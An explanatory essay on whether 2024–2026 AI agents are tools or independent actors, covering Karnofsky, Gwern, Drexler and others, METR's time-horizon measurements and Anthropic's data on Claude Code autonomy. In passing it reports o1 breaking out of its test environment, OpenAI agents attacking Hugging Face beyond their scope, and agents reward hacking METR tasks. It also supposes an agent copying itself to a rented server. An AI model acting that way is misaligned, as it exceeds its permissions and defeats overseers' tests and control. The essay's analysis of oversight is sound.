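# What the AI agents of 2024 to 2026 show about whether AI is a tool or an independent actor

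## What the tool-versus-agent question asks

An AI agent is a computer system that works towards a goal by choosing and carrying out a series of actions, such as running commands, opening web pages, editing files or sending messages. It chooses each action based on the result of the last one. Since 2024, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have sold agents that write software, operate a computer through its screen and help with research. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, has measured rapid growth in the length of task that agents can finish. People concerned with the risks of AI have argued since at least 2011 about whether advanced AI remains a tool that people direct or becomes an actor in its own right, and the spread of agents has revived that debate.

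Much of the confusion comes from the word "agent," which can mean a program that takes actions or a being with purposes of its own. Arguments often begin with the first meaning and end with the second. Following a single task from start to finish is enough to distinguish the two meanings.

### One coding task, step by step

Suppose a developer maintains the software for an online shop, including a program that calculates when a customer's warranty ends. An automated test for leap years fails. A purchase on 29 February 2024 should carry a warranty until 28 February 2025, but the program crashes. The developer opens a coding agent and gives it the goal of finding out why the test fails and fixing the fault.

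The model is the part of the agent that processes the request. It is a trained neural network that takes in text or images, produces text or commands, and then stops. It cannot open a file on its own. The scaffold, which some developers call the "harness", is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. The scaffold assembles the first input from the developer's request, some standing instructions and a list of available commands, such as those for reading files and running tests.

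The model returns a short plan (reproduce the crash, find the calculation, correct it, test again) and a first command, which is to run the failing test. The scaffold checks whether the developer has allowed commands of this kind, runs it, and adds the result to the text. The result is an error message reporting that the day is out of range for the month. The scaffold then sends the whole text back to the model. The next command opens the file named in the error message, where the program calculates the end of the warranty by adding one to the year. This gives 29 February 2025, which does not exist. The model proposes an edit that uses 1 March if the date does not exist. The next command reruns the test, which fails again, this time because the test requires 28 February. A second edit corrects the date, and a final command shows every test passing. The model then returns a message with no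 command in it, which the scaffold treats as the end of the job. The developer reads the change and accepts it.

An agent is a model in a scaffold that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal. By this definition, the goal may be the agent's own or someone else's. In the example, it was the developer's throughout, although the developer never mentioned the file, the error message or 1 March. A tool, in the strict sense, acts only as a person directs, and that person chooses the goal and usually the actions. An independent actor sets or revises its own goals and pursues them without anyone having assigned them. Autonomy is how much an agent does between human decisions, which in the example was half a dozen commands. It depends as much on how the model is set up as on the model itself. The same model has far less autonomy if the developer changes one setting so that the scaffold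 requires permission before each command.

### Whether people would keep the last step for themselves

*Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012) drew the line between tool and agent at the point where the scaffold runs the command. Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, was explaining why GiveWell did not recommend donations to the Singularity Institute, which worked on the dangers of superhuman AI. He objected, among other things, that the Institute simply assumed an advanced AI would be an agent, meaning a system that takes actions to maximise some quantity. This definition is narrower than the one above and includes having a goal.

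His counterexample was Google Maps, which scores possible routes, displays the best one and leaves the user free to ignore it. He then wrote out one set of instructions for a tool and another for an agent. Both begin by calculating which action A would maximise a parameter P, given a data set D. The tool then summarises the calculation for a person, while the agent executes A. Wherever programmers can separate the first step from the second, they can choose which second step to use, and Karnofsky thought the steps were separable in most or all modern software. He concluded that tool mode "ought to be our default picture" of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine far more intelligent than people in every relevant way.

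Removing the part of the scaffold that runs commands would turn the warranty agent into a tool, with the model's output shown as a suggestion on a screen. But the agent doesn't fit Karnofsky's scheme neatly. His first step works on fixed data and finishes before the second begins, whereas the coding agent alternated between calculation and execution, and learned that its first edit was wrong by making the edit and running a test. Karnofsky had partly foreseen this. He wrote that a tool might have a small set of safe actions for gathering data, and that its developers could let it skip particular human checks once experience had shown that those checks were unnecessary. He also answered the suggestion that rival teams would build agents anyway in a race for power. He said they would be ignoring conventional wisdom out of "shortsighted greed", and that the remedy was security against such people.

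His position is a prediction about how agents would arrive, so their existence in 2024 to 2026 does not refute it. He expected that AI systems would normally display proposed actions for a person to approve, that they would gain more autonomy one field at a time after trials, and that powerful systems would seldom act without review. It would count against him if developers handed over control first and collected the evidence afterwards.

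In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern Branwen expected people to give up the last step, and gave an economic reason and a technical one. The economic reason rests on Amdahl's law, which limits how much a process can speed up when only part of it gets faster. If a person takes up a share h of the total time, and the machine's part becomes s times faster, the whole process becomes 1/(h + (1 − h)/s) times faster. However large s grows, the speedup cannot exceed 1/h. In his example, a person overseeing a high-frequency trading program accounts for half the delay in each decision, so speeding up the program can at most double the speed of decisions. A developer who spends ten minutes checking what an agent wrote in ten minutes faces the same limit. If a better agent needs only one minute, checking takes up ten elevenths of the total time, and the developer is more tempted to skip it.

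Speed matters, but the person may also stop adding anything. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of chess programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves themselves. Later the human players mostly picked among moves the program suggested. According to Gwern, from about 2007 human mistakes increasingly decided games, and some were as trivial as a misclick.

The technical reason is that acting makes a system smarter. A system that can choose which data to learn from, how long to compute and when to consult an outside database should outperform one that can't. AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, first learned to predict human players' moves, then went from professional to superhuman strength by playing against itself. Gwern adds what he calls a trivial proof. An agent can always decline to act, so it can match any tool and sometimes do better, provided it has enough data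 to learn when acting doesn't help.

The economic argument bears more directly on the question than the technical one. Many of the "actions" in the technical argument take place inside the network or during its training, and a system could have all of them and still only display a route. The economic argument concerns handing over the last step, and it yields testable predictions. Firms would turn chat models into agents as soon as the agents were not "considerably worse", users would approve more and read less, and law and the fear of disasters would slow the shift without removing the pressure behind it. It would be evidence against him if customers who were offered both kinds kept choosing the supervised one because it gave better results. The short post *Tools want to become agents* describes another way a tool could become an agent. If someone asks a tool for the best plan within given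 resources, those resources include the AI itself, which is unusually effective, so the best plan is likely to give it a job.

None of this settles whose goals the agent would pursue. Gwern's title refers to what AIs want, but the economic half of his essay is about what customers want.

### Bounded services or one general agent

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, K. Eric Drexler (2019) disputed the idea that AI research must end in a single agent that improves itself and pursues goals on the scale of the world. He instead described a growing range of services that perform tasks for clients, including the task of developing new services. His standard example was translation. A superb translation system might need deep knowledge of psychology, history and chemistry, but its task still ends when it returns the translated text. Services typically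 deliver "bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times".

Drexler's scheme includes agents, but in a talk at EA Global (2018), a conference of the effective altruism movement, he called them "not central, they are products". He granted in his report that people will want systems that plan and act in the world, but denied that a unified, self-modifying agent would be worth the trouble. He argued that a full range of services could do whatever such an agent could, and that people could test the parts separately, compare rival versions and set some systems to check others. Development would also stay separate from use, because developers would train a system and then release a fixed version that does not modify itself while in use.

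In discussing competition, he separated tactical control from strategic decisions, which Gwern treats as one. He thought quicker reactions in markets and on battlefields could well persuade people to hand tactical control to AI systems. He saw only a weak incentive to hand over strategic decisions, because they have higher stakes, need less speed, and allow people to evaluate advice before acting on it.

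Someone who held this view in 2019 would have expected the agents of 2024 to 2026 to be numerous and limited, each with a task that ends. They would also have expected AI research to be automated piece by piece while people chose its direction. The warranty agent fits these expectations reasonably well. A system that carried its own aims from one job to the next would count against Drexler's view, as would a company that let an agent decide the company's purpose.

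Drexler's expectation of diverse, task-focused systems has held up less well. Most of today's agents run on a handful of general models that can translate a letter, repair a program and plan a holiday. Instructions, permissions and the scaffold therefore keep an agent to its task much more than limits on the model's abilities do, and they are easy to change. Drexler saw "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, thought that AGI would probably come unless someone actively prevented it, and called for more study of how agent-like behaviour might emerge among interacting services.

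### Whether control would last

Vitalik Buterin, a technology enthusiast and co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, wrote his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism* as a 10,000-word response to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (Fortune, 2023). The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #27* summarises its view that technology is often great for humanity, but AI may be different. Buterin argues that earlier inventions extended what people could do, while a sufficiently advanced AI would be a new kind of mind that might overtake people and, even if all went well, keep them as something like pets. A year later, in *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) restated the fear as "doom, or irreversible human disempowerment". He wanted developers to keep building technology, but to favour technologies that help people defend themselves over those that help them do harm.

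Buterin said these outcomes follow if people build the technology in the wrong ways. He gave no date, so three calm years would hardly prove him wrong. On his view, there are early signs to watch for, such as agents pursuing goals that nobody gave them, or decisions that people find they can no longer reverse.

*Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the companion site to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, goes further and argues that training an AI to be more effective tends to make it more driven, so engineers can't get a docile tool just by wanting one. One of its examples is OpenAI's model o1, which broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests. That episode supports only half of this claim, because o1 crossed a boundary to complete the task its testers had set. This shows initiative in how the model pursued a goal, but doesn't settle whether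 it has goals of its own.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, defended the opposite view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that AI is a tool which people can and should keep under control, and that this requires no technical breakthrough or drastic policy. Like electricity and the internet, which they also call normal technologies, AI will in their view have large economic effects, but these will take decades because organisations change slowly, especially where mistakes have serious consequences. They distinguish what a system can do from the power people give it over the world, and they think familiar methods such as audits, monitoring and restricted permissions can limit that power even as systems become more capable. They expect more and more human work to consist of specifying what AI should do and overseeing it.

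If this view is right, test scores from 2024 to 2026 should have risen much faster than the unsupervised use of agents in consequential work. Accidents should also be of a recognisable kind, which investigators can trace to loose permissions or poor isolation. Agents that got round well-built controls would count seriously against the view.

Firms that dropped their human checks and prospered would also be evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor, who disagree with Gwern on this point. Both sides expect competition to decide the matter. Gwern argues that the person in the loop is a cost that rivals will cut, while Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a system its owner cannot control is a bad product, because control is part of what the customer pays for. Either view could be right in one industry and wrong in another, and trading and medicine are obvious candidates for such a difference. Only evidence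 about what buyers do can settle the question.

### Five questions to put to any agent

An impressive demonstration can seem to support several of these positions at once. Asking the same five questions about every case makes it harder to credit an agent with more than it did.

1. Who set the goal? Someone usually wrote an instruction, and it is worth finding out who. Agents break a goal into smaller ones, such as getting the tests to run at all. These count as assigned if they serve the original goal and would lapse along with it.
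2. Who chose the steps? The developer in the example chose none of them. A user who dictates each edit chooses nearly all.
3. How much did the agent do before a person intervened? An intervention is a human correction, answer or takeover while the agent is at work. A long stretch without one has two possible explanations: the agent needed no help, or nobody was watching.
4. What did the scaffold and the people around it supply? In the warranty case the answer includes the test that expected 28 February. Somebody had written it beforehand, and without it the agent would have finished with the wrong date and reported success.
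5. Did it stay within scope? Scope is the set of systems and actions that an agent has authorisation to touch or take. An agent that deletes a failing test has probably left it, and so, far more seriously, did the OpenAI agents that attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026.

The difficulty of a task is separate from how independently an agent does it. One agent may help with a very hard proof while a mathematician approves every line, and another may sort email unattended for a month.

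The first three questions can also have different answers for the same agent. Suppose the same developer gives the agent a larger task at six in the evening and then goes home. The agent must replace the shop's payment library with a newer one, keep every test passing, and change nothing outside one folder. By eight the next morning it has run several hundred commands, given up on one approach around midnight and started another, and written forty new tests. It chose almost every step and worked for fourteen hours without an intervention, so it scores about as high as an agent can on the second and third questions. It scores as low on the first as it did with the warranty date, because the developer picked the goal, and a different request would have set the same agent to work on something else.

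The answer to the first question would begin to change if the agent had finished its work on the payment library and then copied itself to a rented server, which the work didn't require. Even then, an investigator would first have to rule out more ordinary explanations. The agent might have misread an instruction, acted on a stray line of text in a file it opened, or repeated a habit that had earned high scores in training.

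## METR's measurements of task length

The best-known evidence about what agents can do comes from METR, which rates a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person needs to finish it. An agent's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that METR expects it to complete half the time or, in a stricter version, 80% of the time. METR assigns every task, so even a horizon of a year could not show that an agent had goals of its own. Horizons still matter to the debate because Gwern expected people to hand over the last step once agents were good enough, and METR's chart is the longest record of how good they have become.

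### From timed people to a success curve

New models soon score close to full marks on benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks that researchers use to compare AI systems, and the next benchmark uses a different scale. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that no single test was both easy enough to register GPT-2, a 2019 model that could barely write a coherent paragraph, and hard enough to challenge Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) solved this by combining three sets of tasks and measuring them all by how long they take a human. The shortest were 66 single steps of software work that take a person between one and thirty seconds. RE-Bench supplied much longer tasks, AI research problems on which most experts can make progress in eight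 hours. The rest came from HCAST, a collection of software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks.

METR first times people doing the tasks. It hires professionals with about five years' experience on average and generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the agents. According to a review of the paper on the blog emptysqua.re, METR paid them extra for speed or success, and they failed if they gave up, submitted a wrong answer or ran past eight hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to slow outliers than an ordinary average does. For times of one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. Where METR has no reliable human times, it uses an expert's estimate or the time someone took while checking that the task worked.

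According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page with METR's current figures, staff put a model into a scaffold, adjust the set-up on a small group of practice tasks, and then run the agent six times on each task in a larger group. A program scores the results. The runs should take about a day, but with breakdowns, repairs and checks for cheating, the process usually takes one to two weeks or more.

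For each model, METR then fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones. If t is the human time for a task and H is the 50% horizon, the predicted chance of success is:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−b × log₂(H/t)))

The number b sets how steeply the chance of success falls with each doubling of task length. When t equals H, the logarithm is zero and p is one half. The 80% horizon is the shorter time at which p is 0.8.

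Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had a 50% horizon of 289 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes on the original suite. A success rate of 80% means odds of four to one, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.386. Task length doubles 3.42 times between 27 and 289 minutes, so b is 1.386 divided by 3.42, or about 0.41. Each doubling therefore cuts the odds of success by about a third. A one-hour task is 2.27 doublings shorter than the 50% horizon, and 0.41 × 2.27 is 0.93, which corresponds to a success rate of about 72%. A 16-hour task is 1.73 doublings longer than the 50% horizon, and the same calculation gives a success rate of about 33%.

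On this curve, the agent's success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer. It fails more than a quarter of the tasks that take a person one hour, but finishes a third of those that take two working days. A 50% success rate is an average across tasks of a given length, and the agent may always complete some of them and never complete others. METR reports that on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, a GPT-5 agent succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

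On METR's tasks, the time a human needed strongly predicted whether an agent would succeed. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the announcement that accompanied the paper, suggests this is because agents usually have the knowledge for each single step but struggle more to string many steps together. The relationship does not hold everywhere. On SWE-Lancer, a test built from paid freelance software jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success, although price should track an engineer's hours fairly well. Thomas Kwa, a main author of the time-horizon paper, mentions this result in a METR note on the method's limitations and writes that he still doesn't know the reason.

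The 80% horizon is an imperfect guide to whether an agent is dependable, because METR takes it from the same two-parameter curve. An agent that improves on very long tasks can flatten the curve and so lower its 80% horizon. The problem is worse at stricter thresholds. Extending the Opus 4.5 curve to a 99% success rate gives a horizon of about seven seconds, which mostly reflects the shape of the formula. Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% horizon properly would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task length, with faults in far fewer than 1% of them. This limitation matters in practice because he also thinks some work is worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more.

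### The series from GPT-4 to Claude Mythos Preview

In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded its suite from 170 to 228 tasks, released it as Time Horizon 1.1, and used it to remeasure 14 models. The table gives the main points in the series, with METR's 95% intervals.

| Model | Date | 50% horizon | 95% interval | March 2026 correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes | Before |
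| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes | Before |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 minutes | Before |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes | Before |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes | Before |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | After |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | tested March 2026 | at least 16 hours | beyond the suite's reliable range | After |

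On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, a penalty that curve-fitting software applies to keep estimates from becoming extreme. The correction lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. The figure for Opus 4.6, for example, fell from about 14.5 hours to about 12. The first five rows show METR's January values, which predate the correction, so the more recent of them are probably somewhat too high. When METR added Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

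The table leaves out some models, and METR's own list is also incomplete. In May 2026 the list still had no time horizons for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, and METR asks readers not to treat its reporting as a complete record of the most capable models.

METR has published widely differing doubling times for this growth. In its original paper, published in March 2025, it put the doubling time since 2019 at about seven months. After adding models released up to November 2025, it got 196 days on the old suite. On the January suite, it got 131 days for models released since the start of 2023 and 89 days for those since the start of 2024. These figures also predate the March correction. A horizon that doubles every 196 days grows about 3.6-fold in a year, compared with about sevenfold at 131 days and about 17-fold at 89 days.

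Some of the apparent speeding-up came from the change in tasks. On the old suite, the estimated doubling time since 2023 was 165 days for a largely overlapping set of models, and revising the suite shortened it by a fifth. The new suite lowered METR's estimates for two early models, both versions of GPT-4, by 35% and 57%, and raised those for the later GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 by 55% and 11%, which made the trend steeper. METR also changed its testing software, but that made much less difference. It considers the new suite an improvement, but thinks the added tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty.

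### What an hour on METR's scale means

According to METR's page, the time horizon is based on how long tasks take people, though it is often misread as how long an agent can work by itself. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they take fewer actions and look up less. So the agent that spent fourteen hours replacing a payment library overnight did not demonstrate a 14-hour horizon. Its place on METR's scale depends on how long a programmer would need for the same job, which might be two hours or two weeks, and on how often the agent succeeds at jobs of that size.

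METR counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could divide them up. A long task in METR's sense is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts.

METR times people who are new to the material, so it advises thinking of a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or a freelance contractor two hours. The developer who maintains the online shop might correct the warranty date in five minutes, while a contractor who had never seen the program might need 40. METR would record this as a task of about 40 minutes, but an agent that completed it would save the developer five minutes.

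When METR applied the method to other fields, it found similar exponential growth from very different starting points. Kwa reports that horizons in mathematics are close to those in software, while those for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter. He estimates Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

None of METR's tasks includes work with other people. The agent gets its instructions at the start and receives no advice, complaints or changes of plan along the way. This makes the tasks harder in one way, since a user would normally answer questions or point out mistakes. But it also removes the need to find out what a client wants, persuade a colleague or deal with a rival. Kwa says a three-year horizon could mean that an AI can replace a person who gets ordinary feedback from a manager for three years, or that it can do the whole job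 with no feedback. He says there is no right answer, because no task in the suite involves a human over several turns.

For the same reason, a manager cannot work out from an agent's horizon how much supervision it needs. If the horizon doubles and the agent needs help half as often, the remaining failures will probably be more complicated, so each will take a person longer to sort out. To calculate how much time the agent saves, the manager would need records of how long people spend writing instructions, waiting, checking output and doing parts of the job themselves. METR doesn't collect these in its tests.

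### How rough a single value is

METR can estimate a model's horizon only if the suite has enough tasks that the model fails. By January 2026, such tasks were running short. Of the 228 tasks, 31 took a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of those and relied on estimates for the other 26. The larger suite did reduce the uncertainty for Opus 4.5, whose upper bound fell from 4.4 times the central estimate on the old suite to 2.3 times on the new one. But Opus 4.6 then solved some of the hardest tasks, and its interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

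After that result, METR researcher David Rein wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) quotes him and concludes that the apparent acceleration of early 2026 could be real or a statistical artefact. Ajeya Cotra took the same figure more seriously in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). In January, she had forecast that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance that it would stay below about 15. Seven weeks later, after METR put Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, she already found this forecast much too conservative, although she didn't take the 12 hours literally either. The two reactions are compatible because the test could show that Opus 4.6 was well ahead of earlier models, but not by how much.

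METR calculates its intervals by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing random samples of the tasks and runs and recalculating the horizon for each. The intervals show how much the result depends on the choice of tasks, but they don't account for errors in the human times, which METR bases only on successful attempts. If one person finishes a task in two hours and two others give up after six, METR records two hours. Kwa defends leaving out the failures because people often failed for reasons unrelated to difficulty, but he accepts that counting them would increase the measured task lengths.

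In a later reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that taking failed human attempts into account raises horizons by 28% to 47%. Including the uncertainty in the human times widens the intervals around the models' horizons by 14%. If METR's testers as a group were faster or slower than typical experts by as much as individual testers differ from one another, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3. A reported horizon of five hours could then mean anything from about two to eleven hours, and the choice of tasks adds further uncertainty.

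Cheating also makes the measurements less certain. METR counts a run as reward hacking when the agent scores well in a way the task's designers didn't intend. It removed or rewrote some tasks in January partly because they were easy to cheat on. For each new model, staff use keyword searches and language models to flag suspicious runs, then several people review those runs and decide the scores.

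The rule for scoring cheated runs can greatly change the result. Suppose an agent makes six attempts at a long task, succeeds honestly in two, cheats in two and fails in two. Its success rate is 33% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if METR discards the cheated runs, and 67% if cheating counts as success. On a curve as shallow as the one for Opus 4.5, the difference between 33% and 67% corresponds to about 3.4 doublings of task length. If the same split held across the suite, the choice of rule would change the horizon about tenfold.

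In June 2026, METR gave three values for the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it scored cheating, and did not regard the figures as robust. Quoting any one of them means accepting a rule for how to score cheating, so none can be added to the series as an ordinary measurement.

### Why METR still trusts the long-run slope

METR's arguments for its method mainly support its estimate of the growth rate. Many errors affect every model alike and cancel out when METR compares one year with another. If its testers took twice as long as good engineers would, every horizon would be double what it should be, but the doubling time would stay the same. The models also tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks, so comparing two models' horizons is somewhat more reliable than measuring either one alone.

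The size of the total change also makes the estimated doubling time less sensitive to measurement errors. Between GPT-2 in February 2019 and Opus 4.5 in November 2025, the horizon rose from about two seconds to nearly five hours, or about 13 doublings. Kwa remarks that it hardly matters whether GPT-2's true horizon was half a second or three seconds. The first and last points alone would give a doubling time of about 5.4 months if it was half a second and about 6.5 months if it was three. METR's checks found that random errors in the human completion times also had little effect. ErnestScribbler independently reached the same conclusion, and found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis.

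This defence is much weaker for recent growth, because an error that affects only the longest tasks doesn't cancel out. Kwa credits his colleague Tom Cunningham with pointing out that METR lacks human times for most of those tasks, so it could be misjudging how much progress accelerated in 2025. Suppose METR's estimates for the long tasks are twice their true length, so that the January value for Opus 4.5 should be 160 minutes instead of 320. The doubling time measured from GPT-4 then rises from about five months to about six. Measured from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, nine months before Opus 4.5, it rises from under four months to more than six, and most of the acceleration disappears.

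METR may also have given harder tasks to stronger people. If so, they would have finished faster than the average tester, making the hard tasks look shorter than they should, and METR would be underestimating recent growth. ErnestScribbler could not test this possibility, and the post asks METR for the data needed to do so.

The exponential curve has reasonable support. Kwa and colleagues found that it fitted the models of 2019 to 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which rises faster and faster towards a fixed date. METR doesn't fit a curve that levels off, because it has seen no slowdown from which to estimate the ceiling. The 50% and 80% horizons have also grown at similar rates. This evidence doesn't show that the trend must continue, and Kwa warns that speculation about horizons of months or years is "fraught", partly because reasonable people could choose different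 long tasks and get different trends.

### Messy work and human graders

A reliable growth rate is useful only if the tasks resemble ordinary work. In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin argues that METR's benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers, because the tasks are contrived and METR timed a small, biased sample of its peers. The sampling problem mainly affects the level of the horizons, and it affects their growth rate only if the bias changes with task length. The objection that the tasks are contrived is harder to answer, and Witkin takes some of his evidence from METR's own paper, which lists systematic differences between its tasks and real ones. In METR's tasks, programs score every answer, no other agents take part, few tasks involve a scarce resource, and very few penalize mistakes heavily.

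Kwa and colleagues found that agents did worse on the messier tasks in their suite. Later METR research found that performance also dropped substantially when graders judged the work as a whole instead of only running automatic tests. The warranty agent's correction, for example, passes the test for 29 February, so an automatic grader gives it full marks. A developer reviewing it might still reject it because it repeats a calculation found elsewhere in the shop's software, or because it will be hard to understand in a year.

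Automatic scoring also makes METR's tasks resemble the ones companies use to train models. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts many problems, a program checks the answers, and training strengthens whatever led to the correct ones, so any task a program can grade can be used for training. Test designers who want gradable tasks that don't exaggerate real-world ability would therefore have to make them more realistic than the companies' training tasks, which Kwa admits is hard. The designers also tend to pick tasks that models can't do yet but might in a year or two, which could bias the selection even when each task is fair.

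So an agent with a 12-hour horizon could still do poorly at much shorter jobs. In many of these jobs, according to Lee, one piece of work depends on another, goals change as the project goes on, it may be unclear what needs doing, and colleagues can disagree afterwards about whether someone did the work well.

### The update of November 2026

METR tried to address both weaknesses, the shortage of long tasks and the lack of judgment, in an update on 20 November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented evidence from tests of publicly available models on abilities that could speed up AI research. They also wrote in the rest of the title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The new suite includes more open-ended tasks and tasks estimated to take humans far longer than those in the original suite,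 according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises MIT Technology Review's reporting.

Citing the technology publication The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. He adds that the length of task models can finish keeps doubling roughly every 3.6 months, which would be a tenfold increase in a year.

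METR's original chart showed a doubling every seven months. Both press accounts say four, which would make the reported 3.6 months a slight acceleration. METR's January estimates for models since 2024 are a better comparison. They were 109 days on the old suite and 89 on the new one, so the reported rate, at about 110 days, is almost the same as the first and slower than the second. All three estimates, from overlapping but different sets of tasks, are under four months, so growth since 2024 has probably been faster than the seven-month trend, but they don't show that it is still speeding up.

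A work week fits the earlier series reasonably well. Opus 4.6 was measured at about 12 hours in February, and seven months of growth at the reported rate, up to Astra's release in September, would bring that to about 46. But Opus 4.6's interval reached 66 hours, which is more than a work week, so the central figures may agree partly by luck. The harder tasks also have a drawback, because Faisal notes that the human times in the new suite are mostly estimates, and any claim about recent growth depends on those times.

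Models did worse on the judgment-heavy tasks. In one, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR researchers found none of the proposals useful. Such an evaluation has no answer key, and its designer has to notice which ability matters, guess how a model might score well without having it, and choose something researchers can afford to run. In another task, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than humans. METR had already included a set of rated conceptual arguments among the five tasks it used to test Claude Opus 5.5 before its release in September. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary of that test, but METR (2026) wrote the first draft and approved the final text.

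The models have nevertheless improved at designing evaluations. METR placed newer ones such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier the models had been "clearly below the bar". This is hard to reconcile with the finding that no proposal was useful. Most likely, the bar marks a respectable attempt, and METR wants more than that before it spends staff time on a test. Two verbal grades a year apart are not enough to calculate a doubling time. METR has only a few judgment tasks, and its researcher Matt Putz told MIT Technology Review that such work is "much harder to study, and especially to quantify".

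Sayash Kapoor, who with Narayanan argues that AI is a normal technology, welcomed the more creative evaluations and was not surprised that models did badly on open-ended work. The result fits his view but doesn't show how long the weakness will last. Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer immediately. It is harder to use for choosing a research direction, because it may take years to find out whether the choice was right. Models' judgment could improve faster if companies find a good substitute for the automatic check. Otherwise, the length of the checkable tasks that models can complete could keep doubling while people still have to decide what is worth doing.

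OpenAI published evidence of a similar gap two days before METR's update. Its models did worse on real tasks assigned by its employees than on the easier, more checkable tasks in METR's original suite. The author and investor Ramez Naam then tried to measure the gap using internal data published by OpenAI and Google DeepMind. At an 80% success rate, Faisal reports, Naam found horizons on real work of about nine minutes at Google and, after an adjustment, 16 minutes at OpenAI. The horizons he extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times as long. These ratios depend on Naam's adjustment and on how each company selected its tasks, and people disagree about what the gap means. Even if the true gap is several times smaller, an employee who used METR's chart to decide which jobs to leave unchecked would trust the agent with jobs that are much too long.

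## How people use coding agents

Leaving an agent's work unchecked is a choice about autonomy, and company records now give some idea of how often people make it. Much of the detail comes from Anthropic, which sells Claude Code, a coding agent much like the one in the warranty example. Its paper *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) uses two kinds of data. The first is complete Claude Code sessions, which show a job from the first request to the last reply. The second is a random sample of 998,481 tool calls, which are single actions such as running a command or sending an email. These calls come from Anthropic's public API, which other firms use to build their own agents on Claude. The API sample covers thousands of customers, but it shows only individual actions because Anthropic can't reliably link a customer's calls into sessions.

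Privacy rules barred the researchers from reading the underlying transcripts, so they had Claude classify them. They checked its classifications against internal data where they could. The company was studying its own product with its own model, and some of the figures below depend on how accurately Claude classified what people were doing.

### How long the agent works at a stretch

Anthropic measured autonomy in Claude Code by the length of a turn, the time from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months, but the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. It fell somewhat after mid-January, perhaps because the number of users doubled in a few weeks and because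 people returning from the holidays switched from hobby projects to narrower work tasks.

These figures cover interactive sessions, in which a person types requests and reads replies. They leave out agents that a script starts on a schedule, which may well account for the longest unattended runs. Even so, the typical use of a coding agent in early 2026 was much more like the warranty repair than the overnight replacement of the payment library.

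### Why approvals and interruptions rise together

By default, Claude Code asks permission before each action, but users can turn off these requests by switching on full auto-approval. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions of experience did this in about 20% of sessions, and that the share had passed 40% by 750 sessions. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often. People with around ten sessions interrupted it in 5% of turns, compared with about 9% for those with much more experience.

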